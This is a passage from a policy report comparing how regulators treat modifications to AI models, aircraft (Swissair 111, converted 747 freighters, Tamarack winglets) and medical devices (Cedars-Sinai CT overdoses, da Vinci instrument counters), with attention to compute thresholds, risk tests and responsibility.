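When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold. At least one company has since described training far above it. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released the model Composer 2, and users soon worked out that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed this and said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model.

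If so, Cursor added about three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold. Moonshot's published figures of 32 billion active parameters and roughly 30 trillion training tokens suggest that Kimi K2.5 took about 6×10^24 FLOP to train. Composer 2 would then have taken about 2.4×10^25 FLOP in total, which would put it above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, although Kimi K2.5 would fall below it.

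This is a rough calculation from a remark on social media, and Cursor may not have counted compute the way the Commission does, but a factor of nine leaves plenty of room for error. The one-third criterion gives the right answer for a company like this, because Cursor did most of the training and Moonshot could not have tested the result.

#### What the criterion leaves open

The guidelines don't specify whether the compute from successive changes is added together. Suppose an adapter further trains the model that used 3×10^25 FLOP, in three rounds of 4×10^24 each. No single round reaches the 10^25 threshold, but together they total 1.2×10^25. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, since the Act counts cumulative compute elsewhere. If three unrelated companies each did one round, it is not obvious that any would have to count the others' compute. The FDA and the FAA both tell companies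 to consider earlier changes, and the Commission could add a similar instruction in one sentence.

It is also unclear who must update a modified model's documentation when the change falls below the threshold. Orrick thinks the guidelines leave this with the original provider by implication, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. The provider may not know about the change, and the Act doesn't require the modifier to report it. Orrick therefore suggests contracts that restrict some kinds of fine-tuning and require modifiers to report changes, allow audits and cover any fines the provider incurs because of those changes.

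A developer can negotiate such terms with customers of its hosted service. If it releases the model's weights openly, imposing those terms could disqualify it from the Act's open-source exemptions. The Commission allows reasonable, proportionate safety restrictions, but a developer can hardly audit people who downloaded its model anonymously.

### Tests based on altered safeguards and risk

Williams and colleagues propose a test that starts from what the modifier did to the model's safety. It has three steps:

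1. Ask whether the original model is already subject to regulation. If it isn't, the modifier owes nothing extra.
2. Ask whether the modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way. If it did, it is covered.
3. If it didn't, ask whether it had some other reason to believe that its change could have created an unacceptable risk.

For the last step, a regulator could list signs of risk, such as a warning from the developer about that type of modification, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of compute.

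A company covered by the test would have to register with the regulator, explain what it had changed and why, and show that the risk is still acceptable. It could, for example, show that the change doesn't materially affect the developer's safety case, or that it has added safeguards or restricted who can use the model. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for everyone and binding duties for developers, and impose these duties on modifiers only if modified models still caused enough harm.

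The test covers someone who removes a model's refusals for a few cents, which the one-third criterion does not. Its weakness is the word "knowingly". A company that trains a model on harmless medical messages and never tests the result may not know that it has weakened anything, so the test could give companies a reason not to check. Williams and colleagues accept that modifiers would have to judge the risk themselves and may not be able to measure their compute accurately. They suggest measuring the amount of training data instead, but that would also fail to cover a modifier who uses only ten harmful examples.

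Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), combine a compute threshold with what they call consequence scanning, a structured search for risks that a modification creates or increases. They also propose testing the original and modified models jointly and recording them in a database, with simpler procedures for small companies. Their scheme requires the modifier to look for new risks, which partly closes the gap that "knowingly" leaves open. But a scan can miss risks that the people doing it don't think of. Someone working through a list of possible consequences for a message sorter, for example, might never check whether it will now explain how to poison someone.

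### The same changes under different tests

The table applies the three AI tests to five changes. It assumes that the hospital's sorter is a high-risk system and that the model underneath it is regulated and took 3×10^25 FLOP to train.

| Change | Article 25(1) | One-third criterion | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger removes an open-weight model's refusals with ten examples | No, unless the result is or becomes a high-risk system | No | Yes |
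| The hospital retrains the sorter and weakens it by accident | Yes, if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | No | Only if it had reason to expect unacceptable risk |
| The hospital lets the sorter cancel appointments | Probably, unless its provider planned for this | No | Only if it had reason to expect unacceptable risk |
| The hospital ranks patients with a general chatbot it hasn't modified | Yes, if the chatbot was not already high-risk | No | No |
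| An adapter adds 6×10^24 FLOP of medical training | Only if it also triggers one of the three conditions for systems | Only if it can't know or estimate the original compute | Possibly, because of the compute and the new abilities |

Article 25 works best for the changes a hospital is likely to make, and worst for a dangerous model that isn't part of any high-risk product. It is also fairly easy to avoid. A provider can add a sentence to its terms, and a modifier can argue that the provider foresaw the change in the original assessment. A regulator has to read the assessment, and often test the system, to settle that argument.

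The one-third criterion is the easiest of the three to apply, at least for a company that has good records and a developer willing to share the figure it needs. It is reasonable for identifying companies that have in effect built a new model. As a safety test, it fails for most fine-tuning, and other fractions probably wouldn't work much better, because a threshold low enough to cover the ten harmful examples would also cover practically everyone who has ever fine-tuned a model.

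Williams and colleagues' test tracks the risk most closely, but it is also the hardest to administer. A regulator would have to establish what the modifier knew, and for an open-weight model it may not even know who the modifier is. Every test here fails when the modifier is anonymous, because nobody can contact that person even if the rule makes them a provider.

The FDA's approach could improve the rules for companies a regulator can find. A device maker sets specifications, and a repairer can test whether the device still meets them. Model developers rarely give adapters anything comparable. If a developer stated that its model refuses at least 97% of the requests in a named public test, an adapter could run the test before and after fine-tuning to see whether the refusal rate had fallen below that level. A drop to 70% would trigger further duties, regardless of the adapter's intent or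 how much compute it had used.

Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that a modifier could show it has stayed within the developer's safety case. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found that safety scores were unstable after fine-tuning, so the range would have to allow for this, and the modifier should run the test several times. The hospital still couldn't use the results to judge how the sorter handles heart attacks. For that, the software company would have to publish its own range, such as the share of known emergencies that the sorter labels "now", and the hospital would have to repeat the test whenever it changed anything.

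## Aircraft modified after sale

The FAA restricted three aircraft modifications after they had received STCs, the certificates that approve major changes to an aircraft's design. It banned an entertainment network on Swissair's MD-11s, cut the payload of a cargo conversion of the Boeing 747 by nearly half, and grounded small Cessna jets fitted with a type of winglet until the winglets' designer had a fix.

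| Role | Swissair's MD-11s | 747 freighters | Cessna winglets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built the aircraft | McDonnell Douglas | Boeing | Cessna |
| Designed the change | Interactive Flight Technologies and Hollingsead | Hayes International | Tamarack |
| Approved it | Santa Barbara Aerospace, on the FAA's behalf | Mainly the FAA's Atlanta office | The European regulator, then the FAA |
| Installed it | Hollingsead | Central Texas Airborne Systems, among others | Tamarack and its service centres |
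| Operated the aircraft | Swissair | Cargo airlines | Mostly private owners |

### Swissair 111

On the night of 2 September 1998, about 53 minutes after Swissair Flight 111 left New York for Geneva, its pilots noticed an odd smell and a little smoke. A fire was spreading above the cockpit ceiling, but they took the smoke for an air-conditioning fault and turned towards Halifax. The fire disabled most of their instruments, and the aircraft hit the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board.

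A year earlier, Swissair had fitted this aircraft with a network that let passengers watch films, shop and gamble at their seats. The supplier, Interactive Flight Technologies (IFT), came from the gaming-machine business and offered to install it free in return for a share of the gambling revenue. Swissair turned IFT down in 1994, when its engineering company, SR Technics, judged the system underdeveloped, and again in 1995 because of the system's weight and power needs. Swissair's marketing department then persuaded management to reconsider, according to the project history in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *In-flight entertainment network (IFEN)*.

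#### Who did what

IFT knew how to build the screens and computers but not how to fit them into an airliner. In July 1996 it hired Hollingsead International to design the connection to the aircraft and install the system. Hollingsead hired Santa Barbara Aerospace, which the FAA had authorised to issue supplemental type certificates on the agency's behalf. Santa Barbara held the certificate and was responsible for keeping the design airworthy. SR Technics specified what the network should do and inspected Hollingsead's work. The Swiss regulator accepted the American certificate without checking the design itself.

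The contract between IFT and Hollingsead left the airline to define how the network would connect to the aircraft's power. Swissair's specification didn't mention the subject, and the Canadian board found no record that either company had specifically asked about it. IFT believed that SR Technics was approving how the network fitted into the aircraft, while Swissair believed it was only confirming that IFT had followed the specification.

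Hollingsead first planned to power the network from the cabin buses, which supply non-essential cabin equipment. In an emergency, MD-11 pilots can cut off these buses with a single switch. The cabin buses couldn't supply enough power for the whole network, so Hollingsead moved four of its six power units to a main bus that the switch didn't control. It never considered what this would do to the pilots' emergency procedure. Its staff later said they hadn't known how the MD-11 shed electrical load, but Hollingsead's draft analysis from August 1996 had described it.

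Revenue was disappointing, so Swissair soon cut the network back to first and business class, which meant 61 seats on the accident aircraft instead of the planned 257. The cabin buses might have been able to power the smaller version, but Hollingsead didn't update the approved electrical analysis. SR Technics needed that analysis before returning the aircraft to service, and noticed only after the crash that it had never received a copy.

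Santa Barbara told the FAA in August 1996 that the network was "non-essential, non-required" and that no failure in it could endanger the aircraft. It also wrote that the pilots' panels wouldn't change. Hollingsead later put five circuit breakers in the cockpit, and Santa Barbara didn't tell the FAA. Part of Santa Barbara's letter described a telephone installation, but neither Santa Barbara nor the FAA noticed. The FAA asked for a head-impact test on the tray tables and more evidence on flammability. A press investigation reposted by PlaneSafe reported that no FAA employee reviewed the design, and that the FAA had briefly revoked Santa Barbara's authority in 1996.

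The specification called for a lockable master switch in the cabin, but IFT preferred to control the network through software, and it faced a financial penalty whenever passengers couldn't use the system. Santa Barbara worried in September 1996 that the missing switch might prevent certification, but left no record of pursuing it. At Swissair's insistence, the companies gave the pilots a small circuit breaker that could shut the network down. Cabin crew had to go to the cockpit whenever the system froze, and reboots account for 412 of the 620 entries in the accident aircraft's maintenance log for the network. Swissair asked for a proper switch in October 1997 and still didn't have one when the aircraft crashed.

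Even after the crash, the FAA had trouble establishing how the network was wired. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reports that four FAA specialists spent about four hours on the certification file in October 1998 and wrongly concluded that the network was on a cabin bus and so complied with the rules. The FAA corrected the error three weeks later.

#### What started the fire

The board found that the fire most likely began with arcing, in which current jumps from a damaged wire and produces intense heat. Arcing had melted copper on one of the network's power cables, in the area where the fire probably started. According to the findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, this arc was probably connected with the start of the fire, but the board couldn't determine whether it came first. Steenblik's *Swissair 111* (2003) quotes the lead investigator, Vic Gerden,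 as strongly suspecting that at least one more wire was involved. Investigators never found that wire, which could have belonged to the network or to the original aircraft.

The circuit breakers didn't trip, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* notes that breakers of this common type couldn't protect against every kind of arcing. The flames then spread across the covering of the insulation blankets, which had met the flammability standards of the time. Gerden said the accident would not have happened without this and other flammable material. So even if the network's cable did arc first, the original design and the certification standards had allowed plenty of flammable material for it to ignite.

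According to Gerden, connecting the network to the wrong bus played no part in starting or spreading the fire, because the fire was well under way when the pilots turned the cabin buses off. The board also concluded that the pilots couldn't have landed safely even if they had understood the danger at once. The FAA (2022) reproduces the board's conclusions, which separate causes from risks that investigators found but couldn't show to have played a direct role. The failure to fit the network into the aircraft's emergency procedures is one of those risks. It is good evidence that the approval process could miss a serious mistake, but it didn't cause the deaths on Flight 111.

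#### Recommendation A03-04 and the US rules

Regulators dealt with the insulation fairly quickly, and by June 2000 they had ordered its removal from more than 1,900 aircraft. The approval process took much longer to change.

In 2003 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended that regulators require some quantitative analysis of every system added under a supplemental type certificate (STC), to ensure that the system works with the aircraft's approved procedures. Transport Canada, the regulator, replied that its existing rules were adequate and that not every system needed such an analysis. It promised guidance and training instead. The board rated this reply unsatisfactory, then "Satisfactory in Part" in 2004. *TSB Recommendation A03-04* shows that the rating never improved. The board closed the file in March 2020 because guidance had reduced the risk enough, although some risk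 could remain. Under one guidance document, from 2006, entertainment systems should not share a bus with anything needed for safe flight and must have a means of cutting their power.

Transport Canada had a point, because a calculation of how often a power unit fails wouldn't necessarily have revealed that the unit was on the wrong bus. Someone only had to ask whether the cabin switch would still turn off everything pilots expected it to. But the board was right that the process let companies skip this question by calling a system non-essential.

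FlightGlobal's *Swissair crash* reports that the FAA found the companies had installed the network without considering the MD-11's electrical design concept. The agency banned the network, which Swissair had already switched off in October 1998. When the FAA looked at other recent projects, it found drawings that let the installer choose a wire's route. Some modifiers had put power wires into bundles that the original manufacturer had to keep isolated. In response, the FAA wrote a policy, summarised by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, telling applicants to specify exact routes. It made the policy final in January 2002, but only as guidance.

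Binding US rules on wiring followed in 2007. They treat an aircraft's wiring as a system that needs its own safety assessment, although an STC that doesn't make a "significant" change can often still be approved under older standards. In 2024 the FAA rewrote section 25.1309, the system safety rule that the board had criticised 21 years earlier. The new version requires applicants to consider how systems affect one another, but it doesn't require the quantitative analysis of every added system that the board had asked for.

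### The GATX-Airlog 747 freighters

The modified 747s never had a fatal crash, but the evidence against their design is much stronger. GATX-Airlog sold conversions of old passenger 747s into freighters. It had no engineering staff, so its predecessor had hired Hayes International, later called Pemco, to design the conversion and obtain the supplemental type certificates (STCs). The FAA approved the design in 1988, and ten aircraft were converted between then and 1994.

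The approval depended on how Hayes showed that the altered aircraft was strong enough. *GATX/Airlog Co. v. United States* (2002), a Ninth Circuit appeals decision, describes two methods. An engineer can calculate the forces on the aircraft in flight, how they spread through its structure, and whether each part can bear its share. Or the engineer can compare each altered section with a similar section of an aircraft the regulator has already approved. Hayes used the second method, which Airlog described as cheaper and faster. It works much like a 510(k) for a medical device, and the comparison fails if the two designs aren't similar enough.

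In a January 1996 order, the FAA admitted that it had approved the supplemental type certificates in error, having wrongly found the design identical to an earlier freighter conversion. According to the Federal Register (1996), Hayes had cut a 324-square-foot opening in the side of the fuselage for a cargo door but hadn't reinforced the skin in front of it. The main deck floor also lacked straps to keep its beams from buckling.

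#### The missing strength

With the required safety factor of 1.5, pulling out of a dive at 2.5g, or two and a half times the normal force of gravity, calls for a strength of 3.75g. The FAA calculated that a fully loaded conversion with its weight towards the front could bear only 55% of that, or about 2.1g. Engineers express the shortfall as a margin of safety, which must not be negative:

margin = actual strength / required strength − 1 = 0.55 − 1 = −0.45

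A typical 747 meets a load above 2g about once every 15,000 flight hours. If the ten freighters each flew 3,000 hours a year, together they would meet such a load about twice a year. The aircraft involved would risk breaking up only if its cargo was badly placed. Inspections wouldn't have helped, because the fuselage could buckle without warning.

In 1991 a pilot recovered a converted 747 from a dive at 3g with 163,800 pounds of cargo on board, well below the permitted maximum. The FAA later estimated that the loads had come within 10% of collapsing the fuselage, and that another 6,700 pounds near the front could have broken it. A consultant for GATX-Airlog argued that the incident was evidence that the structure was slightly stronger than the FAA thought. The FAA replied that nobody had measured the actual loads.

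Hayes had much of the evidence from the start. Its March 1988 engineering report contains more than 100 negative margins of safety. Hayes recommended a reinforcing strap for the floor but didn't calculate whether it would be enough. The FAA accepted the same data for a newer 747 model in 1994, and two further STCs raised the permitted payload on the assumption that the earlier ones were sound.

The installation was also poor. Inspectors found 216 misdrilled, open or badly placed holes on one aircraft. The FAA discovered the design weakness only after an operator's request to use a different repair for ageing skin joints led the agency to re-examine the conversion.

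Boeing could have exposed the problem much earlier. Its own freighter conversion included the reinforcing plates that Hayes left out, and its data showed that the structure would be far too weak without them. The FAA used those data in 1995 to confirm its findings, but in 1988 Boeing had no general duty to give the data to a competitor.

#### The order and the lawsuits

The order cut the maximum payload from 220,000 pounds to 120,000. An average flight carried about 150,000, so the airlines couldn't operate profitably and took the aircraft out of service. The FAA couldn't prescribe a repair because nobody had calculated the internal loads needed to design one. More than two years later, the FAA approved the first 12 of a series of modifications, based partly on a computer model by Israel Aircraft Industries, as Norris reported in Flight International. One aircraft was flying again by March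 1999.

The litigation lasted far longer. Evergreen, an airline with three of the aircraft, claimed about $160 million from GATX and settled for an undisclosed sum. In early 2001 a California federal court awarded another operator, Kalitta Air, $47.5 million plus interest for breach of contract and failure to disclose information. Norris reported that GATX planned to appeal and had taken a $100 million charge against its 2000 results.

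Airlog sued the FAA for $8.3 million, arguing that the agency had been negligent in approving the conversion. Airlog lost, even though the FAA had admitted error. The Ninth Circuit held in 2002 that deciding which technical data are good enough involves a kind of policy judgment that US law doesn't let people sue the government over.

Kalitta also sued the installer, Central Texas Airborne Systems, for not investigating whether the design needed a reinforcing plate. After a first trial in 2001 and a mistrial in 2005, a third jury found that the installer had not been negligent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California entered judgment for the installer in March 2012 in its *Order Denying CTAS's Motion for Ruling on Special Relationship*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the result in *Kalitta Air L.L.C. v. Central Texas Airborne System Inc* (2013), explaining that the jury could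 hear evidence that Hayes had left the plate out deliberately. If so, Hayes would have been less likely to add it just because an installer asked.

The design and the FAA's approval of it both failed, but only the company that sold the conversions is known to have paid. Payment by the seller helps a buyer who has a contract and a solvent seller, but it would do less for someone under the flight path, who has neither.

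### Tamarack's winglets

Winglets are the upturned ends on many aircraft wings. They save fuel but also bend the wing more, so adding them to an older aircraft usually means strengthening the wing, which adds weight. Tamarack Aerospace, a small company in Idaho, avoided this extra weight by adding a movable surface near each wingtip. According to AOPA, the US aircraft owners' association, a control unit moves these surfaces to reduce the load on the wing when that load rises. The surfaces have to move together, because the aircraft rolls if only one moves.

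On 30 November 2018 a Cessna Citation with this system rolled left soon after taking off from Indiana for Chicago. The pilot couldn't recover, and all three people on board died. In spring 2019 European and US regulators effectively grounded the 91 Citations that had the winglets, according to FlightGlobal. Tamarack filed for bankruptcy protection that June. The aircraft returned to service in July after regulators accepted a modification that included strips to push a surface back to neutral if it lost power.

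In November 2021, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to the left wing's system moving out of step with the right, for reasons it couldn't establish. Investigators also noted five earlier reports of uncommanded rolls in aircraft with the system, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Tamarack Mod In Crash*. Tamarack rejected the conclusion, arguing that the physical evidence showed both surfaces working and in matching positions at impact. AviationPros carried its statement as *Tamarack Aerospace Group Strongly Disputes Findings of Probable Cause* (2021).

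Tamarack petitioned the NTSB to reconsider in January 2022 and, unusually, succeeded. AIN's *NTSB Revises Probable Cause for Citation Accident* (2024) gives the new finding: the aircraft rolled left, the pilot couldn't recover, and the evidence didn't establish why the roll began. A company release, republished by 50SKYSHADES as *NTSB Finds Tamarack Winglets Not to Blame in 2018 Indiana Fatal Accident*, overstates this finding in its headline. In the passage it quotes, the NTSB says only that the evidence doesn't sufficiently show that the system caused the upset.

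The crash therefore can't count as a fatal accident caused by a modification, or as proof that the modification was safe. Regulators grounded the aircraft before anyone had settled what happened in Indiana, because they had reports of other aircraft rolling unexpectedly and a plausible way for the system to cause it. If the reporting duty is meant to catch faults early, it worked roughly as it should, though the groundings nearly ruined a company that nobody has shown to be responsible for the crash.

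### What the cases have in common

Swissair's network and the 747 conversion both received approval without adequate proof that the altered aircraft worked as a whole. In the MD-11, nobody checked how the new power supply worked with the pilots' emergency switch. In the 747s, Hayes compared sections with those of another aircraft instead of tracing the loads through the converted aircraft. Tamarack is a less clear example because its system was designed around an interaction with the wing, and the public evidence doesn't establish that regulators failed to examine that interaction.

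A hospital that changes its message sorter could easily repeat the Swissair mistake. Suppose its plan for a software failure is to shut down the patient website, so that patients phone instead. If the software company has since connected the sorter to the hospital's email too, shutting down the website no longer stops the sorter. Tests of the model or the sorter alone wouldn't reveal this, so someone has to run through the hospital's emergency plan with the new connection in place.

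The original manufacturer had no part in designing any of the three changes, and its knowledge would probably have helped with two of them. Hollingsead did the main installation on the accident aircraft in September 1997, but its electrical analyses didn't cite the manufacturer's MD-11 wiring diagrams until a version approved the following month. As with the 747s, there were concerns about converted Boeing 727s. Other companies had turned more than 200 727s into freighters, Lopez reported, and FAA inspections found possible faults in some of the designs and installations. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA proposed restricting the freighters' loads because it was concerned that the converters had worked without Boeing's data on how loads travel through the structure. The proposal affected 32 operators.

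This supports requiring manufacturers to share technical data more than it supports making them responsible for other companies' changes. Boeing had all the data it needed when it developed the MAX from its own 737, and two of the planes still crashed.

One aircraft can also have several modifications. The Swissair MD-11 had four STCs from four holders, one of them McDonnell Douglas. Installers were supposed to check that multiple STCs were compatible, but while investigating accidents in 2010, the NTSB found that the FAA gave them no guidance on how to assess the STCs' effects on one another.

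These are selected failures, so they are weak evidence of how often modifications go wrong. The FAA has issued tens of thousands of STCs, and most airliners carry several. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airliner killed more than one person, so approved modifications can't be causing many airline disasters. No accident rate for modified aircraft seems to have been published. Such a rate could still mislead, because the converted 747s would have counted as safe. None had a fatal crash, although some flew for years with about half the required strength.

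## Medical devices altered after sale

A regulator approved Swissair's network, the 747 freighters and Tamarack's winglets before they flew with customers. Many changes to medical devices, however, get no outside review, because US law treats them as repairs or as part of how a hospital uses its equipment. One Los Angeles hospital overexposed 206 patients to radiation after changing a scanner's settings. But companies that clean and resell used "single-use" devices must meet a manufacturer's duties, and their safety record looks fairly good.

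### The Cedars-Sinai overdoses

A CT brain perfusion scan helps doctors find the parts of a stroke patient's brain that are short of blood. The scanner repeatedly X-rays the same few centimetres of the head while an injected dye flows through. The doses add up, so each exposure has to be weak. The total dose to the skin is typically about 0.5 gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation.

In February 2008 Cedars-Sinai Medical Center began using its own protocol (a stored set of scanner settings) for these CT scans, hoping to learn more about patients' blood flow. Over the next 18 months patients received 3 to 4 Gy, up to eight times the expected dose, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA CT overdose probe focuses on Cedars-Sinai*. The hospital found out in August 2009, when a patient called about patchy hair loss. Brice (2009), in *Custom CT protocol exposes Cedars-Sinai patients to excessive dose*,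 traced the overexposure to the hospital's protocol.

Cedars-Sinai blamed the overexposure on "a misunderstanding about an embedded default setting", according to Health Imaging's *Cedars-Sinai explains CT perfusion radiation overexposure*. The New York Times reported in 2010 that the feature involved was automatic exposure control, which adjusts the X-ray beam to reach the image quality the operator has chosen. Hospitals considered it a safety feature because it often lowers the dose. But it raises the dose when it is set to produce a very clear image, which a perfusion scan doesn't need.

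A physicist could have caught the mistake before any patient was scanned by scanning a plastic model of a head and measuring the dose. The scanner also displayed a dose figure on the operator's screen for each scan, so the staff had at least 206 chances to notice. But they needed to know the normal figure to recognize an abnormal one, and the scanner had no alarm to alert them.

Other hospitals made similar mistakes. By October 2010 the FDA knew of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals that used scanners from GE Healthcare and Toshiba. The FDA's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010) reported that neither company had broken the agency's rules. The scanners didn't overexpose anyone when hospitals followed the makers' specifications, and the agency found no evidence that the makers had helped to change the protocols in ways that caused the overdoses.

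The FDA still asked the makers for better instructions, more information about the default protocols, better training, and software that would stop a scanner from giving an unreasonably high dose by accident. This was sensible, because carelessness could explain a mistake at one hospital, but overdoses at six hospitals on two makers' machines probably mean the machines were too easy to set wrongly. Patients had already sued both Cedars-Sinai and GE Healthcare in a class action filed in October 2009, according to AuntMinnie's *Class-action lawsuit hits Cedars-Sinai, GE over CT dose* (2009).

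The true number of overexposed patients may well be higher than 385. As the FDA pointed out, a dose can be higher than intended without causing hair loss or red skin, and then the patient has no reason to complain. If the protocol had only doubled the dose, Cedars-Sinai might have gone on using it for years.

In October 2010 the scanner makers' trade association published a standard for Dose Check. Before a scan, the machine compares the planned dose with values stored by the hospital. If the exam would exceed the alert value, the operator has to confirm the dose and enter a name before the scan can start. The FDA suggested an alert value of 1 Gy for brain perfusion scans. That figure is a standardised index of the scanner's output rather than the dose to a patient's skin, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3 to 4 Gy at Cedars-Sinai. However, scans that far above normal would very probably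 have triggered the alert.

The alert doesn't block a high dose, because a doctor may have a good reason for one. It also depends on the hospital entering a sensible value. Congress still gave hospitals a financial reason to use scanners with the alert. Under a 2014 law, Medicare pays less for scans on machines that don't meet a broader standard, which includes Dose Check. The reduction was 5% in 2016 and has been 15% since 2017.

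### The use counter on surgical robots

The da Vinci is a robot that a surgeon controls from a console, and it holds small instruments called EndoWrists inside the patient's body. Its maker, Intuitive Surgical, puts a counter in each EndoWrist, typically set to ten uses. The counter drops by one each time a hospital uses the instrument, regardless of how long, and the instrument stops working at zero.

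A company called Rebotix found a way to modify the circuit board and reset the counter. In 2019 a family-run repair business, Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), started selling the service to hospitals for 40% less than a new EndoWrist. About six hospitals used it for about six months, according to Koh's (2026) Ninth Circuit opinion in *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*. Intuitive then wrote to the hospitals that they were in breach of contract and that it might stop servicing their robots, and all of them stopped using SIS.

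#### Repair or remanufacturing

SIS and Rebotix described their work as repair, and some of it was, since SIS inspected, cleaned and refurbished the instruments. But a repair is supposed to return a device to its maker's specification, which for an EndoWrist includes the number of uses. A reset instrument can be used more times than Intuitive tested it for. FDA staff therefore told companies in this business that extending the number of uses was remanufacturing and required 510(k) clearance.

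The FDA's position was that the company that had extended the instruments' life had to show they were safe, which didn't mean that the reset instruments were dangerous. In September 2022 the agency cleared the first such product, a pair of surgical scissors for an older generation of the da Vinci. The applicant was Iconocare Concepts, a company connected with another reset business, Restore Robotics. An independent company could therefore meet the maker's burden of proof, at least for one type of instrument, but it took several years, and hospitals use many types.

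#### Safety and sales

Intuitive maintains it introduced the counter because of engineering limits and patient safety. Surgical instruments wear out, and a cable that snaps inside a patient is dangerous. But according to Koh, one of the company's founding business plans described a model "based on recurring revenue rather than revenue from sale of capital equipment". Intuitive's marketing department set the target number of uses, and the company then tested the instruments for safety only up to that number.

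At least some EndoWrists could physically last beyond their ten-use limit. Rebotix ran a representative sample through 29 uses and reported no loss of performance, and it ran a smaller sample past 50 with no sign of material degradation. In 2020, Intuitive itself raised the limit to between 12 and 18 uses for some newer instruments, crediting better design and further testing.

The evidence for resetting has limits too. Rebotix had a commercial interest in its own tests, and six months of data from six hospitals is too little to reveal a rare failure. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1 in 100 after 300 faultless operations. Intuitive asked Rebotix for clinical proof that its service was safe and effective, but neither Rebotix nor SIS answered.

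Still, it is unclear what a good answer would have achieved. Intuitive's contracts let hospitals use only instruments it had made or approved, and its president's testimony indicated that it had no established process for approving third-party EndoWrist repairs until November 2022. SIS argued that the products Intuitive had approved earlier were things like detergents and instrument trays. Intuitive later approved modified EndoWrists from two companies, but SIS said it did so only to settle lawsuits those companies had brought. Koh concluded that a reasonable jury could find the approval process illusory, though it could also have found the opposite.

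A manufacturer's safety claim can be true and also protect its sales. Intuitive sold the new instruments and decided whether anyone could extend the life of the old ones, so hospitals had no good way to tell how much of the limit was based on engineering. The FDA could judge this better because it could review another company's evidence and had no sales at stake.

#### The antitrust cases

SIS sued in 2021, accusing Intuitive of using its dominance in surgical robots to force hospitals to buy its instruments. The outcome depended on what SIS had to prove about the market. When several companies compete to sell a machine, customers can avoid a company that charges too much for parts. A plaintiff in such a market therefore has to show, among other things, that buyers didn't generally know about the restrictions, that they couldn't accurately estimate the machine's lifetime cost, and that switching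 to another machine would be expensive.

After a three-week trial in January 2025, the judge decided to require this proof. SIS had offered none and accepted judgment against it. According to Law360's *Robo-Surgery Co., FTC Urge 9th Circ. To Revive Antitrust Case*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, also urged the appeals court to revive the case. However, the *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* formally supported neither side.

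The Ninth Circuit reversed the judgment on 13 August 2026. SIS's expert had put Intuitive's share of the relevant robot market above 99%, so hospitals had almost no alternative, and what they knew when they bought the robot made no difference. The case now returns to the trial court. The judges expressly took no position on whether the counter was in patients' interests.

Hospitals also brought class actions over the servicing of the instruments. One of the three complaints came from Larkin Community Hospital, according to Intuitive's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note on the company's legal exposure. In October 2026 Intuitive announced a $450 million settlement of the hospital class action, subject to a judge's approval, according to Law360's *Intuitive Surgical Strikes $450M Deal In Robot Antitrust Suit*. The settlement doesn't establish that Intuitive broke the law or how often an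 instrument can safely be reused.

An adapter that sued a frontier model developer over similar restrictions would probably have a harder case, because several companies sell frontier models. It would have to prove the points that SIS was excused from proving. The cost of switching might be the easiest to prove, since the adapter would have to rebuild and retest its product on another model. The adapter would have more trouble showing that customers hadn't known about restrictions in the developer's terms of service.

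### The FDA's study of servicing

Device makers have long complained that independent repair companies use poor parts and untrained staff. The repair companies reply that makers withhold manuals, parts and training. In 2017 Congress told the FDA to investigate, and the agency published its *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* in May 2018.

The FDA found very little evidence. It didn't know how many companies serviced devices. A business database listed 4,791, but only 34 of 130 known servicers were in it, so the agency estimated that the true number was between 16,520 and 20,830. Its search of the medical literature produced 502 articles. Only one, a study of powered wheelchairs, tried to address the question, and it didn't give enough detail about who had done the repairs or what went wrong afterwards.

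ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical safety, searched more than 2.1 million reports of device problems from 2006 to 2015. It found only 86 that pointed to maintenance or repair, or 0.004%, and concluded that there was no general safety problem. However, ECRI excluded operators' mistakes in setting up or adjusting a device, so it wouldn't have counted an overdose like those at Cedars-Sinai.

The FDA ran its own search of reports going back to 1992 and found 4,301 that mentioned a repair by a third party. They included 40 deaths and 294 serious injuries. The agency could definitely say that servicing had caused or contributed to only three of the deaths. Two were of engineers working on scanners, and the third happened after a rail for lifting patients was reinstalled incorrectly. A fourth person died when the camera of a remanufactured imaging system fell. The system had never received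 FDA clearance or approval.

Manufacturers had submitted 4,240 of the 4,301 reports. This is unsurprising, since they have a legal duty to report and independent repairers don't. But manufacturers also compete with the repairers, so they can benefit from reports that blame a rival's repair. In the separate file of complaints, however, 29 of the 40 about servicing concerned the original manufacturers and 10 concerned independent companies.

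The FDA's best-known conclusion is that most of the comments, complaints and adverse event reports about bad "servicing" were really about remanufacturing. But by its own count, only 28 of the 68 complaints (41%) concerned remanufacturing. The comments or adverse event reports may account for the majority, and elsewhere in the same document the FDA wrote more cautiously of "a significant portion". Even at 41%, many people were evidently calling design changes repairs.

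The FDA decided not to regulate servicers further. It wouldn't require them to register or report adverse events, and would only encourage them to adopt quality management. It said it would keep regulating remanufacturers as manufacturers, and promised guidance on the difference between servicing and remanufacturing, which it finished in 2024. *CDRH Turns Down Industry Call for Regulatory Controls Over Third-Party Servicers* (Mulero, 2018) reports that manufacturers' associations had wanted more regulation. MITA, the imaging manufacturers' group, kept asking Congress to require servicers to register and report adverse events (MITA, *FDA Report on Medical Device Servicing Rightly Recognizes Need*, 2018).

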